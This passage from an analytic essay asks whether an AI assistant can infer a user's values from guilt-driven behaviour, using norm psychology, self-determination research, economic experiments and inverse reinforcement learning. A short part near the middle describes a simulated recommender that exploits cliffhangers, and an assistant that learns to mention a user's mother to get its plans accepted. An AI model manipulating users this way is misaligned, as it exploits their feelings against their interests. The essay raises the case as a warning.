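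In version A, Leila has internalized the rule and, if she ever deliberately took it on, also avows it. In versions B and C, she has internalized it but doesn't avow it, so Kelly's categories don't distinguish the woman who rejects the rule (B) from the woman who has never considered it (C). Gibbard's test may distinguish them, because acceptance is a disposition. If Leila in version C would defend the rule as soon as a friend questioned it, she arguably accepts it already. But she might instead form her view during that conversation, so the assistant would have had no earlier view to detect.

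### Where the motive comes from

An assistant may know that Leila feels guilty but little else about her motives. How much it can infer from her guilt about her values depends partly on what gives a norm its force, which researchers disagree about.

In *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, Kelly and Davis explain the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people prefer to follow a social norm only if they believe that others follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. On this view, Leila's motive to visit would fade if her siblings stopped visiting and none of her relatives thought it mattered. Her guilt would mostly reflect her beliefs about her family, so the assistant should be slow to treat it as a value of her own. Kelly and Davis accept this account for the norms it describes, but argue that many norms have an intrinsic pull that doesn't depend on beliefs about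 what others do or think.

Kelly sets out four views of where a norm's intrinsic pull might come from, without choosing between them. On the first view, the norm system pairs a rule with a basic emotion such as anger, disgust or shame, and that emotion moves people to follow the rule. Leila's guilt would then drive her visits, but it would show only which feeling her upbringing attached to the rule. She could equally have learned to feel guilty about leaving food on her plate.

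An experiment by Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt, which Sripada and Stich describe, suggests that such pairings can affect judgements as well as actions. They hypnotized people to feel disgust whenever they read a particular neutral word, either "take" or "often", and then asked them to judge short stories. People judged wrongdoing more harshly when the story contained their word, and some even found fault with a character who had done nothing wrong. Later research suggests that disgust from an unrelated source has at most a small effect on moral judgement, so the result doesn't show that feelings determine what people think is wrong. But it is a reason to be careful with Leila's report that staying at home just seems wrong.

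On the second view, the motivation behind norms can come from many sources, including desires, attitudes and the human tendency to imitate. The source could differ between norms, and even between the motive to comply with a norm and the motive to enforce it. Leila's sense of obligation might come from a desire for her parents to be happy, in which case her guilt would be decent evidence of something she cares about. If it came from copying her older sister, her guilt would be much weaker evidence. The assistant would therefore have to consider each duty separately instead of applying one rule to all her guilt.

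The third view, inspired by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, is that people construct emotions such as shame and disgust from simpler feelings of pleasantness, unpleasantness and arousal. "Guilt" would then be partly Leila's interpretation of a bad Sunday evening, and that interpretation could be mistaken. She might be uneasy only because the day departed from her routine, as people can be when they move house or change jobs. Of the four views, this one gives the assistant the least reason to take the word "guilt" at face value.

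Finally, norms might have their own motive, not derived from any other feeling. Kelly suggests thinking of it as a desire-like state whose content is a command, in Leila's case "visit your parents". Her guilt would then be a by-product of disobeying the command, and curing the guilt would leave the command in force. Kelly thinks this view is coherent but expects that researchers would have to support it largely by ruling out the alternatives.

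On all four views, Leila's guilt is a sign that she has internalized a rule, but it doesn't prove that she would endorse it. Her guilt also isn't necessarily a mistake if she doesn't endorse the rule. The philosopher Testini points out that someone who walks into a Hindu temple with shoes on might appropriately feel guilty, and extends the point to norms within families. The visitor's guilt can be fitting because of what the custom means to the people there, even if the visitor has never adopted it.

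### Evolved or learned?

Sripada and Stich think the two mechanisms of the norm system are innate. Every known society has norms, children acquire them early and reliably, and children punish rule-breakers without being taught to. Mechanisms that evolved to handle norms would explain all of this, and learning would explain why norms differ so much between societies.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes disagrees about the mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she argues that young children follow norms through general-purpose learning. Later they usually acquire what she calls a cognitive gadget, a set of mental processes for thinking and talking explicitly about what is permissible. Reading is another of her gadgets. Children aren't born with a mechanism for reading, but they can acquire one in a culture that has writing. So families and schools may pass on the ability to think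 in terms of rules, as well as the rules themselves.

Reading also shows that a mechanism can be involuntary without being innate. People have to learn to read, but a literate adult can hardly look at a short word without reading it. Likewise, we can't tell from Leila's inability to switch off her guilt whether the system that produces it came from evolution or her upbringing.

Whether the guilt will fade could depend on which theory is right. If general learning from reward and punishment sustains the guilt, it should gradually weaken over a series of Sundays at home on which nothing bad happens. If it comes from a dedicated store that stops taking in new rules after adolescence, a few such Sundays may make little difference. Neither theory strictly implies these predictions, since innate systems can adjust and learned habits can persist. But an assistant that expected the guilt to fade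 by itself would be relying on a contested theory.

### When feeling and judgement agree

Many norms are both internalized and avowed. In *Natural Born Jerks?*, Westra and Kelly imagine Alice, who finds the arguments for veganism convincing and notices that more of her friends are giving up animal products. On New Year's Day she announces online that she is going vegan, and people praise her for it. In private she keeps lapsing, until a friend catches her halfway through a meat-covered pizza and gives her a look of disgust. The memory of that look helps her resist the next pizza. Eventually the thought of meat repels her and she never lapses again.

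Alice's shame helped her carry out her own judgement. Some readers will suspect that she only wanted her friends' approval, and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes has suggested that a drive for approval underlies much of what people endorse. Westra and Kelly defend her, arguing that there is nothing wrong with using other people's opinions to become the person one has decided to be.

By the end of the story, neither her conviction nor her revulsion fully explains what Alice eats. Suppose that at each meal her conviction gives the vegan dish a lead of 3 over the meat dish, on the same kind of scale as Leila's scores, that her revulsion adds another 3, and that nothing else separates the dishes. The probability that she chooses the vegan dish is

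1 / (1 + exp(−6)) ≈ 0.998

If she lost either motive, the probability would still be about 0.953, but it would fall to 0.5 if she lost both. Someone who tested the motives one at a time would conclude that each makes a difference of less than five percentage points, although together they account for almost fifty. The question of which motive is the real reason for her choice may therefore have no useful answer.

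Alice's judgement came first and her feelings followed. In version A, Leila probably felt the duty first and came to agree with it later, so her guilt may have influenced her judgement. As long as her guilt and her judgement agree, her assistant can plan the same Sunday whichever came first. The order might matter if her parents joined a choir that rehearsed on Sundays and asked her to come on Saturdays instead. She would easily adapt her view of what daughters owe their parents, but she might still feel guilty at home on Sunday, even though she had seen them the day before.

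## Acting from guilt and acting from conviction: the psychological evidence

In version A, Leila's guilt agrees with her judgement, and in version B the two conflict. Psychologists have tried to measure guilt and conviction separately since the 1980s, mainly by asking people why they do things. Most of this research belongs to Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which sorts motives by how far people experience them as their own. If Leila mentioned that she visits out of guilt, the research would give her assistant little reason to infer that she doesn't value the visits, though it does suggest that guilt without conviction is bad for people.

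### From pressure to enjoyment

*The Self-Regulation Questionnaires* (2022), a collection of the theory's standard measures, orders motives from the most controlled to the most autonomous.

| Motive | Why the person acts | What Leila might say |
|---|---|---|
| **External** | To get a reward or avoid other people's anger | "My mother would be upset if I didn't come." |
| **Introjected** | To avoid guilt or shame, or to protect her self-esteem | "I'd feel like a bad daughter." |
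| **Identified** | Because she thinks the activity is important | "Seeing them matters to me." |
| **Integrated** | Because its importance fits her other values and her sense of who she is | "Looking after my family is part of who I am." |
| **Intrinsic** | Because she enjoys it | "Sundays there are fun." |

A person can have several of these motives at once. "Autonomous" here means self-endorsed, so someone who gladly arranges her life around her family can be fully autonomous. The word "internalized" can also mislead, because in this theory, the more a person has internalized a rule, the more she accepts it. A norm that Kelly would call internalized may therefore only be introjected.

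### Asking people for their reasons

Ryan and Connell introduced the usual questionnaire format in *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization* (1989). They asked schoolchildren to rate reasons for doing their homework from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (very true). The reasons included "Because I'll get in trouble if I don't" (external), "Because I will feel bad about myself if I don't" (introjected), "Because I want to understand the subject" (identified) and "Because it's fun" (intrinsic). Questionnaires for children leave out integrated motives, since few children have worked out how their values fit together.

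If the motives form a scale, neighbouring motives should occur together more often than distant ones. Ryan and Connell tested this with correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Among 355 children, doing homework out of shame correlated at 0.30 with doing it because the teacher would yell, and at 0.34 with wanting to learn. Fear of the teacher and fun, at opposite ends of the scale, correlated at −0.16. Ryan and Connell then dropped eight reasons that varied too little or didn't fit the pattern, which made the pattern more likely to appear in later tests. Still, the same order appeared in three further samples totalling 718 children.

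The collection also includes a questionnaire about friendship, which needs little change to fit Leila's visits. Adults rate each reason from 1 to 7, and researchers average the ratings for each motive. They can then combine the averages into a relative autonomy score:

2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

Suppose Leila gives these ratings:

| | External | Introjected | Identified | Intrinsic | Score |
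|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version A** | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 + 7 − 6 − 4 = 5 |
| **Version B** | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 + 2 − 6 − 4 = 0 |

Possible scores run from −18 to 18. Leila scores higher in version A, as we would hope, but the score is a poor measure of endorsement. If she found the visits dull in version A and rated her enjoyment at 1, her score would fall to −1, below her score in version B, even though she would still firmly endorse going. The formula also deducts six points for guilt she thinks is about right. Anyone who gives every motive the same rating scores 0, whether the ratings are all 1 or all 7.

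An assistant would learn more from the separate ratings. In this example, the guilt ratings are identical, and only the identified rating differs between the two versions.

Even the separate ratings can misclassify a duty that a person endorses. The children's questionnaire counts "Because that's what I'm supposed to do" as an external reason for doing homework. The friendship questionnaire has a similar item, that spending time together is what friends are supposed to do, and counts it as introjected. In version A, Leila could say that visiting is what daughters are supposed to do and mean that it is right for them to visit, but the same scoring would record her conviction as pressure.

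### What goes with guilt

Howard, Bureau and colleagues (2021), in *Student motivation and associated outcomes*, combined 344 samples totalling 223,209 participants to examine how students' motives relate to 26 outcomes. Introjected motives, such as guilt, were associated with greater persistence but also with signs of ill-being. Identified motives, which reflect conviction, had a particularly strong link with persistence, while external motives had none.

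Adults at work show a similar mixture. *Beyond Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Van den Broeck, Howard and colleagues, 2021) combined 124 samples of employees. Those with stronger introjected motives reported more burnout and distress, but also more engagement and job satisfaction. Across 13 outcomes, intrinsic motives (enjoyment) accounted for an estimated 46% of the motives' combined predictive power on average, identified motives (conviction) for 23% and introjected motives for 12%. Conviction predicted job performance better than enjoyment did.

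The type of introjection may matter as well. Some questionnaires cover only guilt and shame, while others also cover pride. Van den Broeck and colleagues mention early evidence that people who act to feel proud fare better than people who act to avoid feeling ashamed. Leila might go partly because she likes thinking of herself as a good daughter, and an assistant that looked only for guilt would miss this.

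A more recent analysis, Hagger and McAnally Star's *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes* (2026), combined 192 studies of employees and found a correlation of −0.15 between introjected motives and burnout. People who worked out of guilt or for self-esteem were slightly less burnt out, the opposite of what Van den Broeck and colleagues had found. But when Hagger and McAnally Star held the other motives constant, stronger introjection went with lower well-being (a standardized coefficient of −0.32), lower engagement (−0.31) and more turnover (0.52). The coefficient for burnout became positive (0.17) but was not statistically significant.

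Such a reversal can happen if people who feel guilty about their work also tend to find it important. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that guilt and conviction correlate at 0.6, and that well-being correlates at 0.4 with conviction and 0.1 with guilt. Guilt looks mildly good for people. But with conviction held constant, the coefficient for guilt is

(0.1 − 0.4 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ −0.22

Among people with equal conviction, those who feel more guilt are worse off. Differences in conviction had hidden the harm associated with guilt. But such estimates can be unstable when motives are closely correlated, so Van den Broeck and colleagues chose a different method.

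If the adjusted results are right, Leila is probably worse off in version B, where she feels as guilty as in version A but lacks the conviction. The results don't show that she would feel better if the assistant cancelled her visits, because all 192 studies were correlational and 157 of them measured everything on a single occasion. Unhappiness may also cause guilt, as it often does in depression, in which case a free Sunday might only give Leila more time to feel bad.

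### Pressure and kindness

Leila visits partly for her parents' sake, so studies of helping are closer to her case than studies of homework or jobs. In *Paths to the Light and Dark Sides of Human Nature*, Donald, Bradshaw and colleagues combined 167 studies, with 75,546 participants, to examine how autonomy and control relate to prosocial behaviour such as helping and cooperating. Their measures of autonomy included people's own motives as well as support from parents, teachers and managers. Control meant pressure from other people or from within.

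Autonomy correlated with prosocial behaviour at 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.32). That is fairly large for psychology, but autonomy accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how prosocial people are. Control correlated with prosocial behaviour at 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero. It correlated with antisocial behaviour at 0.16, but at only 0.02 in the few studies that followed people over time.

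These results should make us doubt that people stay kind because of guilt. Leila might be just as good to her parents if she felt less pressure, provided she cares about them. But Donald and colleagues found few experiments that could test this. In six reports, researchers tried to increase people's autonomy and then measured their prosocial behaviour. The average effect was large, at 1.32 standard deviations, but its confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 2.74, so the results are also consistent with no effect.

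### Does guilt count against a value?

Donald and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between how pressured and how autonomous people reported feeling. If people usually felt pressured into things they didn't endorse, the correlation would be negative. So the assistant would learn very little about whether Leila acts from motives of her own from knowing that she also feels pressured.

Control in that analysis included threats and strict teachers as well as guilt. Ryan and Connell's research isolates guilt better. They asked 972 pupils in four samples why they did things such as keeping promises and not hitting people. Pupils who gave introjected reasons, such as that they would feel like a bad person if they broke a promise, were more likely than others to also give identified reasons, such as that promises are important. The correlation between the two kinds of reasons ranged from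 0.48 to 0.69. If the scores followed a bell curve, between 66% and 74% of the pupils with above-average introjection also had above-average identification.

In one of these samples, empathy also correlated about equally with introjected reasons (0.31) and identified reasons (0.34). Adults had trouble telling the two motives apart, presumably because a child who studies to avoid shame looks much like one who studies because it matters to her. Mothers' ratings of their children's motivation at school correlated at 0.16 with introjected reasons and 0.17 with identified ones.

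These correlations call for some caution, because some children agree with almost any reason on a list, which makes all the motives seem to go together. Ryan and Connell also caution that the reasons people give may not be the causes of what they do, and that reports about guilt and anxiety are especially prone to distortion. But these problems also weaken the inference from guilt to rejection, because the assistant would rely on the same kind of report.

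The theory's definition makes the inference seem safer than it is. *The Self-Regulation Questionnaires* defines introjection as "taking in a regulation but not accepting it as one's own", so a person with an introjected motive has, by definition, not accepted the rule behind it. But the items that measure introjection are mostly about guilt, shame and approval, which Leila can report whether or not she accepts the rule. In version A, she scores high on introjection but doesn't fit the definition.

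Researchers also dispute whether the motives form a single scale. Van den Broeck and colleagues describe a study of 3,435 employees in which the motives were separate factors, and a meta-analysis in which they fell in order along a scale, differing only in degree. Later work found both an overall level of self-determination and something distinctive about each motive. Integrated motives are the exception, because researchers can hardly separate them from identified and intrinsic ones.

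The dispute matters because a single scale suggests that a person has only one position on it, so Leila must be acting from either guilt or conviction. Donald and colleagues instead treat autonomy and control as separate experiences that can occur together, alternate or both be absent. In their view, the relative autonomy score loses information by subtracting one from the other.

### Affection with conditions

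Self-determination theory also offers an explanation of how people acquire duties they feel but don't accept. Under parental conditional regard, parents show more affection when a child meets their expectations, or less when the child doesn't. The child then has to choose between feeling close to her parents and acting on her own wishes. To keep their love, she may internalize their expectations without agreeing with them.

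*Parental conditional regard* (Haines and Schutte, 2022) combined 31 samples of children, adolescents and young adults. Those who reported more conditional regard from their parents also reported more introjected motives (a correlation of 0.33), self-esteem that depended more on meeting expectations (0.29) and more depressive symptoms (0.22). They felt less close to other people, including their parents (−0.24). Introjection was more strongly linked to extra affection than to withdrawn affection, while depressive symptoms were more strongly linked to withdrawn affection. Leila's parents might therefore have been especially loving whenever she gave up a Sunday for the family, without being cold to her at other times.

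If Leila described such a childhood, the assistant would have only weak evidence that the rule isn't really hers. A correlation of 0.33 means that conditional regard accounts for only about 11% of the variation in introjection. The usual questionnaire also relies on what people remember or perceive, with items such as whether they often felt they would lose much of their father's affection if they did poorly at school. A daughter who resents a rule may remember more conditions than one who has accepted it.

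A duty that began this way does not have to stay introjected, either. Deci, Eghrari and colleagues argued in *Facilitating Internalization* (1994) that people naturally tend to take on important but uninteresting activities, and that their social surroundings affect whether they merely introject them. According to Donald and colleagues, people in supportive surroundings get reasons and choices and have their point of view taken seriously, while people in controlling ones face pressure and words like "must" and "should". Leila might come to agree with visiting if her parents explained what the visits meant to them and stopped keeping count. An assistant that reminded her every Friday that she should go could have the opposite effect.

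### Where duty feels like choice

The idea that a felt duty is foreign to the person who feels it may be partly Western. In *A sense of obligation*, Buchtel contrasts Confucian ethics, which encourages people to unite their desires and obligations, with Western philosophies that prize autonomy and may have taught people to separate duty from what they themselves endorse. In *The joy of obligation* (2020), Buchtel argues that Confucian heritage makes meeting obligations more satisfying. If Leila had grown up with this outlook, "I have to see my parents on Sunday" might express no reluctance.

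Several studies fit this argument. Joan Miller and two colleagues (2011) compared how Americans and Indians thought about helping friends and relatives. The Americans associated strong expectations to help with less satisfaction and less choice, but the Indians did not. In diary research by Buchtel and colleagues (2018), people from Confucian-heritage cultures saw more agreement between what they had to do and what they wanted to do than people of Western European heritage did, and they felt more positive about their obligations. In a conference poster, *I Felt a Strong Obligation to Help*, Romens, Tuan and colleagues (2019) found that Indians were more aware of obligations to support others than Euro Americans were, but only the Euro Americans associated these obligations with negative feelings.

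Self-determination theorists reply, with good reason, that people can fully internalize a duty. *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning* (Deci, Ryan and Williams, 1996) reviewed evidence that fully internalized motives, like intrinsic ones, go with good adjustment, even when the activity is only a means to something else. On this view, Indians who are happy to help out of duty have identified with that duty, while Americans who resent it have not. Culture would affect which duties people accept, but acting on an accepted duty would be good for people everywhere. The 2018 diary research partly supports this, since wanting to do something went with positive emotions in both groups.

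But if researchers call a duty internalized whenever people are happy to perform it, happily performed duties could never count as evidence against the theory. Researchers need to measure separately whether people accept the duty, then check whether acceptance explains why they are happy to perform it. Existing questionnaires are badly suited to this because they count some statements of duty as signs of pressure. An Indian respondent who endorses what a good friend is supposed to do could score as more controlled than an American who never thinks about it.

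The meta-analyses don't settle whether these effects vary by culture. Donald and colleagues found no sign that the link between autonomy and helping varied by region, but they had few studies from outside North America and Western Europe. Hagger and McAnally Star found that controlled motives were more strongly linked to burnout and turnover in individualist countries than in collectivist ones. Pressure may do less harm where people expect it, or the questionnaires may more often misclassify accepted duties as pressure in collectivist countries.

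An assistant that had learned mostly from American conversations might treat "I have to" as a complaint. Looking up where Leila's family comes from wouldn't be enough to correct the mistake, because people within any culture differ in which of their duties they accept. Even two sisters talking about the same Sunday lunch could mean opposite things by "I have to."

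## What choices can and cannot show

Since "I have to" can mean opposite things, Leila's assistant might try to learn more from what she does. The pull of a Sunday visit is v + g, where v is what she values in the visit and g is the guilt she avoids by making it. She goes if the pull exceeds the time and effort of the trip, say 4. In simplified forms of versions A and B, a fond Leila might have v = 5 and g = 1, and a guilty Leila v = 1 and g = 5. The pull is 6 for both, so both go.

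Varying the cost of the trip would not help the assistant tell them apart. In the Bradley-Terry model, each of them has a probability of about 0.88 of visiting when the pull exceeds the cost by 2. If roadworks raised the cost to 7, both would usually stay at home. The assistant could work out that v + g is 6 by observing Sundays with different costs, but it would still have one equation with two unknowns. Economists call this an identification problem.

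The assistant needs an event that changes g but not v. Suppose Leila's parents tell her that they would enjoy seeing her as much as ever but won't mind if she takes a Sunday off, and her guilt about that Sunday disappears. The fond Leila still has a pull of 5 toward visiting and 4 against it, so she goes with probability 0.73. The guilty Leila now has a pull of only 1 toward visiting, so she goes with probability 0.05. A few excused Sundays would usually be enough to tell them apart.

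This inference assumes that the excuse reduced g to 0 and that it did not affect v. The assistant can't confirm either assumption from the calendar, and it would need some assumption of this kind no matter how much data it had.

### Why simple explanations don't help

In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner infers what someone wants from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this task has no unique answer unless the learner assumes something about how rational the person is. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation according to how good it is by her own standards. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation. All her biases and lapses are part of the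 planner. The learner sees only the policy and has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) equals that policy.

Any reward function can fit the observed behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann point out three especially crude pairs of planner and reward, and observing Leila's Sundays could not rule out any of them. She might want nothing and drive to her parents by reflex. She might want precisely whatever she does and be perfectly rational. Or she might hate whatever she does and be perfectly bad at getting what she wants.

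More plausible descriptions of the guilty Leila can also differ in her reward and still fit the same choices. In one, her reward for a visit is 6 and she plans perfectly. In another, her reward is 1, and a flaw in her planner inflates the appeal of a visit by 5 whenever she would feel guilty about missing it. Both predict the same choices, including those on excused Sundays. So even if the excuse reveals that g is 5, her behaviour can't show whether the 5 is part of what she wants or gets in the way of it.

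Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation favours the absurd pairs. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given Leila's policy, "she wants whatever she does" takes hardly any extra code. A believable account of her takes more, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Simplicity can also barely distinguish a believable account from its reverse, in which she wants the opposite and always acts against her wants, because adding a couple of minus signs turns one into the other.

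Part of this argument is informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and the claim that believable accounts are complicated is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples such as anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay. This effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the proof that behaviour fits any reward is straightforward, and it holds even for a learner that already knows everything the person would ever do.

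People still judge what others want, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) suggest several in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, including that moral values matter more than tastes and that a learner should remove a person's unconscious prejudices and fears. Under these assumptions, the assistant should prioritise Leila's guilt if it counts as a moral value, but discount it if it counts as an unconscious fear. Someone would have to decide which it is before the assistant could apply either assumption.

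But a system can influence Leila without solving this problem. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that chose one of 1,000 videos each day for a user whose viewing depended equally on real preferences and on susceptibility to tricks such as cliffhangers. When the recommender had information about both and was designed only to get videos watched to the end, users finished about 77% of them but would have been better off doing something else. When it chose the video each user would most enjoy, users finished only about 46% but were better off for watching. These numbers depend on how Gorman and Armstrong built the simulation. Still, guilt could influence Leila in the way cliffhangers influenced the simulated users. If a developer trained her assistant to get its plans accepted, the assistant might learn that mentioning her mother makes her more likely to agree.

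### Giving people a way out

Some economic experiments work rather like the excuse from Leila's parents. Researchers make a request easy to avoid, and reason that people who want to give will still turn up, while those who would give only because they dislike refusing will stay away.

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fund-raisers to 7,668 households around Chicago on behalf of a local children's hospital or a less familiar charity from another state. Some households got no warning, some got a doorknob flyer the day before giving the hour of the visit, and some got a flyer that also had a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that share by 9%, and the flyer with the box reduced it by 23%.

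The plain flyer did not reduce giving, perhaps because some people made sure to be home while others made sure to be out. The box cut the share of households that gave by 28% for the hospital, from a base of 7%, and by 40% for the other charity, from a base of 5%. The drop came from gifts of up to $10. People who wanted to give without talking to a stranger could have donated by post or online, but only one household did.

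DellaVigna and colleagues then fitted a model in which people can enjoy giving but also dislike refusing someone face to face, much like v and g. They estimated that refusing felt as bad as losing $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the other charity, and that half of the donors would rather have avoided the visit. These figures are rough because, according to AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*, only 1,070 households received the flyer with the box, which at these giving rates means something like 30 to 55 donors. DellaVigna and colleagues also caution that people who gave under pressure at the door may support other charities out of conviction.

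In a laboratory experiment, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006, *What you don't know won't hurt me*) gave students $10 to split with an anonymous stranger however they liked. After deciding, the students learned that they could take $9 and leave instead, in which case the stranger would get nothing and never hear about the game. A player who cares only about how much each person gets should refuse this offer, since by staying a selfish player can keep all $10 and a generous one can keep $9 and give away $1. Yet 20 of 61 players (33%) accepted it, including 17 of the 43 who had planned to give something. Only 1 of 24 players (4%) left in a private version of the game, where the stranger would not learn where any money came from even if the player stayed.

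Dana and colleagues sketch a formula for such players. If a player gives m dollars and thinks the stranger expects $5, her satisfaction is

10 − m − a × |5 − m|

where a is how much she minds departing from what the stranger expects. With a = 0.5, she gets 7.5 from giving nothing and 5 from giving $5, so she gives nothing. But leaving is worth 9 to her, because the stranger then expects nothing. Leila would be doing something similar if she volunteered for a dull Sunday shift so that her parents wouldn't expect her. That would be better evidence of pressure than an ordinary Sunday at home, since she would be paying to escape an expectation.

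Other people's attention can also be pleasant. In *The Welfare Effects of Pride and Shame* (2022), Butera, Metcalfe, Morrison and Taubinsky had people earn money for charity by scoring points in a task. They asked what people would pay, or need to be paid, to have their scores revealed to other participants. In *Replication Report* (2023), Fries rechecked the analysis and found two minor coding errors that did not change the conclusions. In the corrected results, the prospect of publicity raised scores by 13 or 14% in all three groups: an online sample, students at Berkeley and a class at Boston University.

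The groups felt quite differently about the publicity, though. The fitted curves imply that online participants would pay to have their scores revealed once they reached about 540 points, and Berkeley students at about 980. The Boston class would pay only once they reached about 1,480, but they averaged just over 800 without publicity. A typical online participant would therefore have felt something like pride, and a typical member of the Boston class something like shame. The extra effort was similar in all three groups, so it would not have revealed this difference.

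Researchers can also vary how much a gift achieves. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) uses "guilt" to mean a dislike of having more than someone else, and finds that it can produce the same choices as strong altruism. But a person with this guilt helps others only until they have as much as she does, whereas an altruist may go further, so varying the payoffs can distinguish the two motives. An assistant could also notice whether Leila does more than the rule requires. If she rings on Wednesdays too, though nobody expects it, guilt about missed Sundays is unlikely to be her only motive.

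### When an excuse misleads

These experiments remove an audience or an expectation, but not a player's conscience. In the private version of Dana and colleagues' game, 13 of 24 players still gave something. Dana and colleagues attribute this to a genuine concern for others, which surely explains some of the giving. But a player who had internalized a rule about sharing might have done the same. *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice* (2018) notes a similar ambiguity in games where researchers label one option moral and the other immoral. A player who picks the moral option may want to do good or only to avoid doing something bad.

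If the guilty Leila's g stays at 5 after her parents excuse her, she will still go. An assistant that assumed g had fallen to 0 would conclude that she values the visit at more than 4, when she actually values it at 1. DellaVigna and colleagues make a similar assumption, that people who are out when the fund-raiser calls do not feel bad about not giving. Someone who would feel too guilty to avoid a fund-raiser for a children's hospital would open the door, give, and look more altruistic than she is. The method is therefore least reliable for guilt that people have internalized most deeply.

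It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and conclude that someone never endorsed a duty because she stops acting on it once excused. Suppose Leila thinks she owes her parents a visit because they count on it. If they sincerely excuse her, she no longer owes them one that day, and she can go for the walk without guilt. Her duty was real and she endorsed it, but duties owed to particular people usually lapse when those people waive them. Similarly, someone who promised to help a friend move house and stays at home when the friend cancels has not shown that she never cared about the promise.

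| What moves Leila | When her parents excuse her | What a simple learner infers | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves seeing them | Goes | Value | Yes |
| She fears their reproach, and resents it | Stays at home | Pressure | Yes |
| She feels guilty whatever they say, and rejects the rule | Goes | Value | No |
| She accepts a duty that she owes to them | Stays at home | Pressure | No |

An assistant could also check whether Leila looks for excuses. If she accepts the duty, she might take an excuse her parents offer, but she would be less likely to go looking for one, which is what the players who took the $9 did. This is only a hint, since people sometimes long for a break from duties they fully accept, such as caring for a sick relative. And if she doesn't accept the duty but feels guilty enough, she might not look for an excuse at all.

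### Guilt is not temptation in reverse

Economists have other models of choices that people don't stand behind, but most are about temptation. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, describe models in which people favour the present over their own earlier plans, models in which a far-sighted self competes with a short-sighted one, and models that treat temptation as an extra attribute of an option. Their own model gives every film or video an enrichment e (its real value to the user) and a temptation t (its immediate appeal). One of the three researchers once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it unwatched four months later. The film is nearly four hours long, and was presumably high in e and low in t.

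In this model, a user chooses the option with the highest score

λe + (1 − λ)t

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Ratings depend on a similar mix, but Anwar and colleagues assume that λ is higher for ratings than for choices, because people reflect more when they rate something. If a user keeps choosing sitcoms but gives documentaries better ratings, the model attributes the difference to temptation.

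Guilt pulls Leila towards the car instead of the sofa, and it can influence her reflection more than her choices. We therefore can't assume that it weakens when she reflects, as the pull of the sofa does. Suppose a Sunday at home is worth 6 to her and a visit is worth 2, and guilt adds a pull of 8 to the visit. On a tired Sunday, she gives worth a weight of 0.7 and guilt a weight of 0.3. The visit scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 and home scores 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so she stays at home. On Monday, the assistant asks her to rate both ways of spending a Sunday. She has felt bad since the evening before, and the weights are now 0.4 and 0.6. The visit scores 5.6 and home scores 2.4, so she rates the visit higher.

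The day at home was worth three times as much to her as a visit. A learner that gave more weight to ratings than to choices would wrongly infer that temptation had kept her from what she values, and it would recommend more visits.

Guilt differs from temptation in other ways too. People who expect to be tempted often try to remove the option in advance, for instance by not buying biscuits. Leila doesn't need to remove the option of visiting. She would like her parents not to expect her, but arranging that might make her feel worse. Guilt is also more likely than temptation to reflect something that matters to other people, such as the lunch her parents have cooked. An assistant that filtered out guilt as it might filter out clickbait could lose some of the reasons she would give for going.

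### Rules as constraints

Some researchers treat a rule as a limit on what a person will do, rather than as a consideration weighed against others. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the learner already knows the reward and ask which constraints best explain the person's behaviour. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes this as finding the set of constraints C that maximizes p(D | C), the probability of the observed behaviour D given those constraints. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm begins with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that raises this probability most. They tested it on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

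Suppose the assistant knows that a visit has a value of 1 and a burden of 4 for the guilty Leila. Without a rule, she would visit with a probability of about 0.05, so eight visits in ten Sundays would be extremely unlikely. A ban on staying at home would explain the visits, but it would rule out the two Sundays when she stayed at home. The assistant would need a rule with exceptions, such as "unless she is ill".

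A constraint can represent a duty that someone doesn't trade off against other things, which v + g can't. The nurse who won't leave before the handover, for example, may not be weighing her duty against her evening plans. With the burden of a visit raised from 4 to 10, Leila would stay at home if she felt a pull of 6, but would still go if she followed a strict rule. An assistant could learn whether she treats the duty this way by watching what she does when a visit is unusually burdensome.

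But the method requires a known reward, and Leila's reward includes v, which the assistant is trying to learn. An assistant that assumed she cared little for her parents would attribute nearly every visit to a rule. *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023) acknowledges a similar limitation. Its model can separate the effect of a norm from what a person privately wants only because it assumes that people privately want money for themselves. This may be reasonable for some games with strangers, and experiments can test it, but few people would assume that a daughter is similarly self-interested toward her parents.

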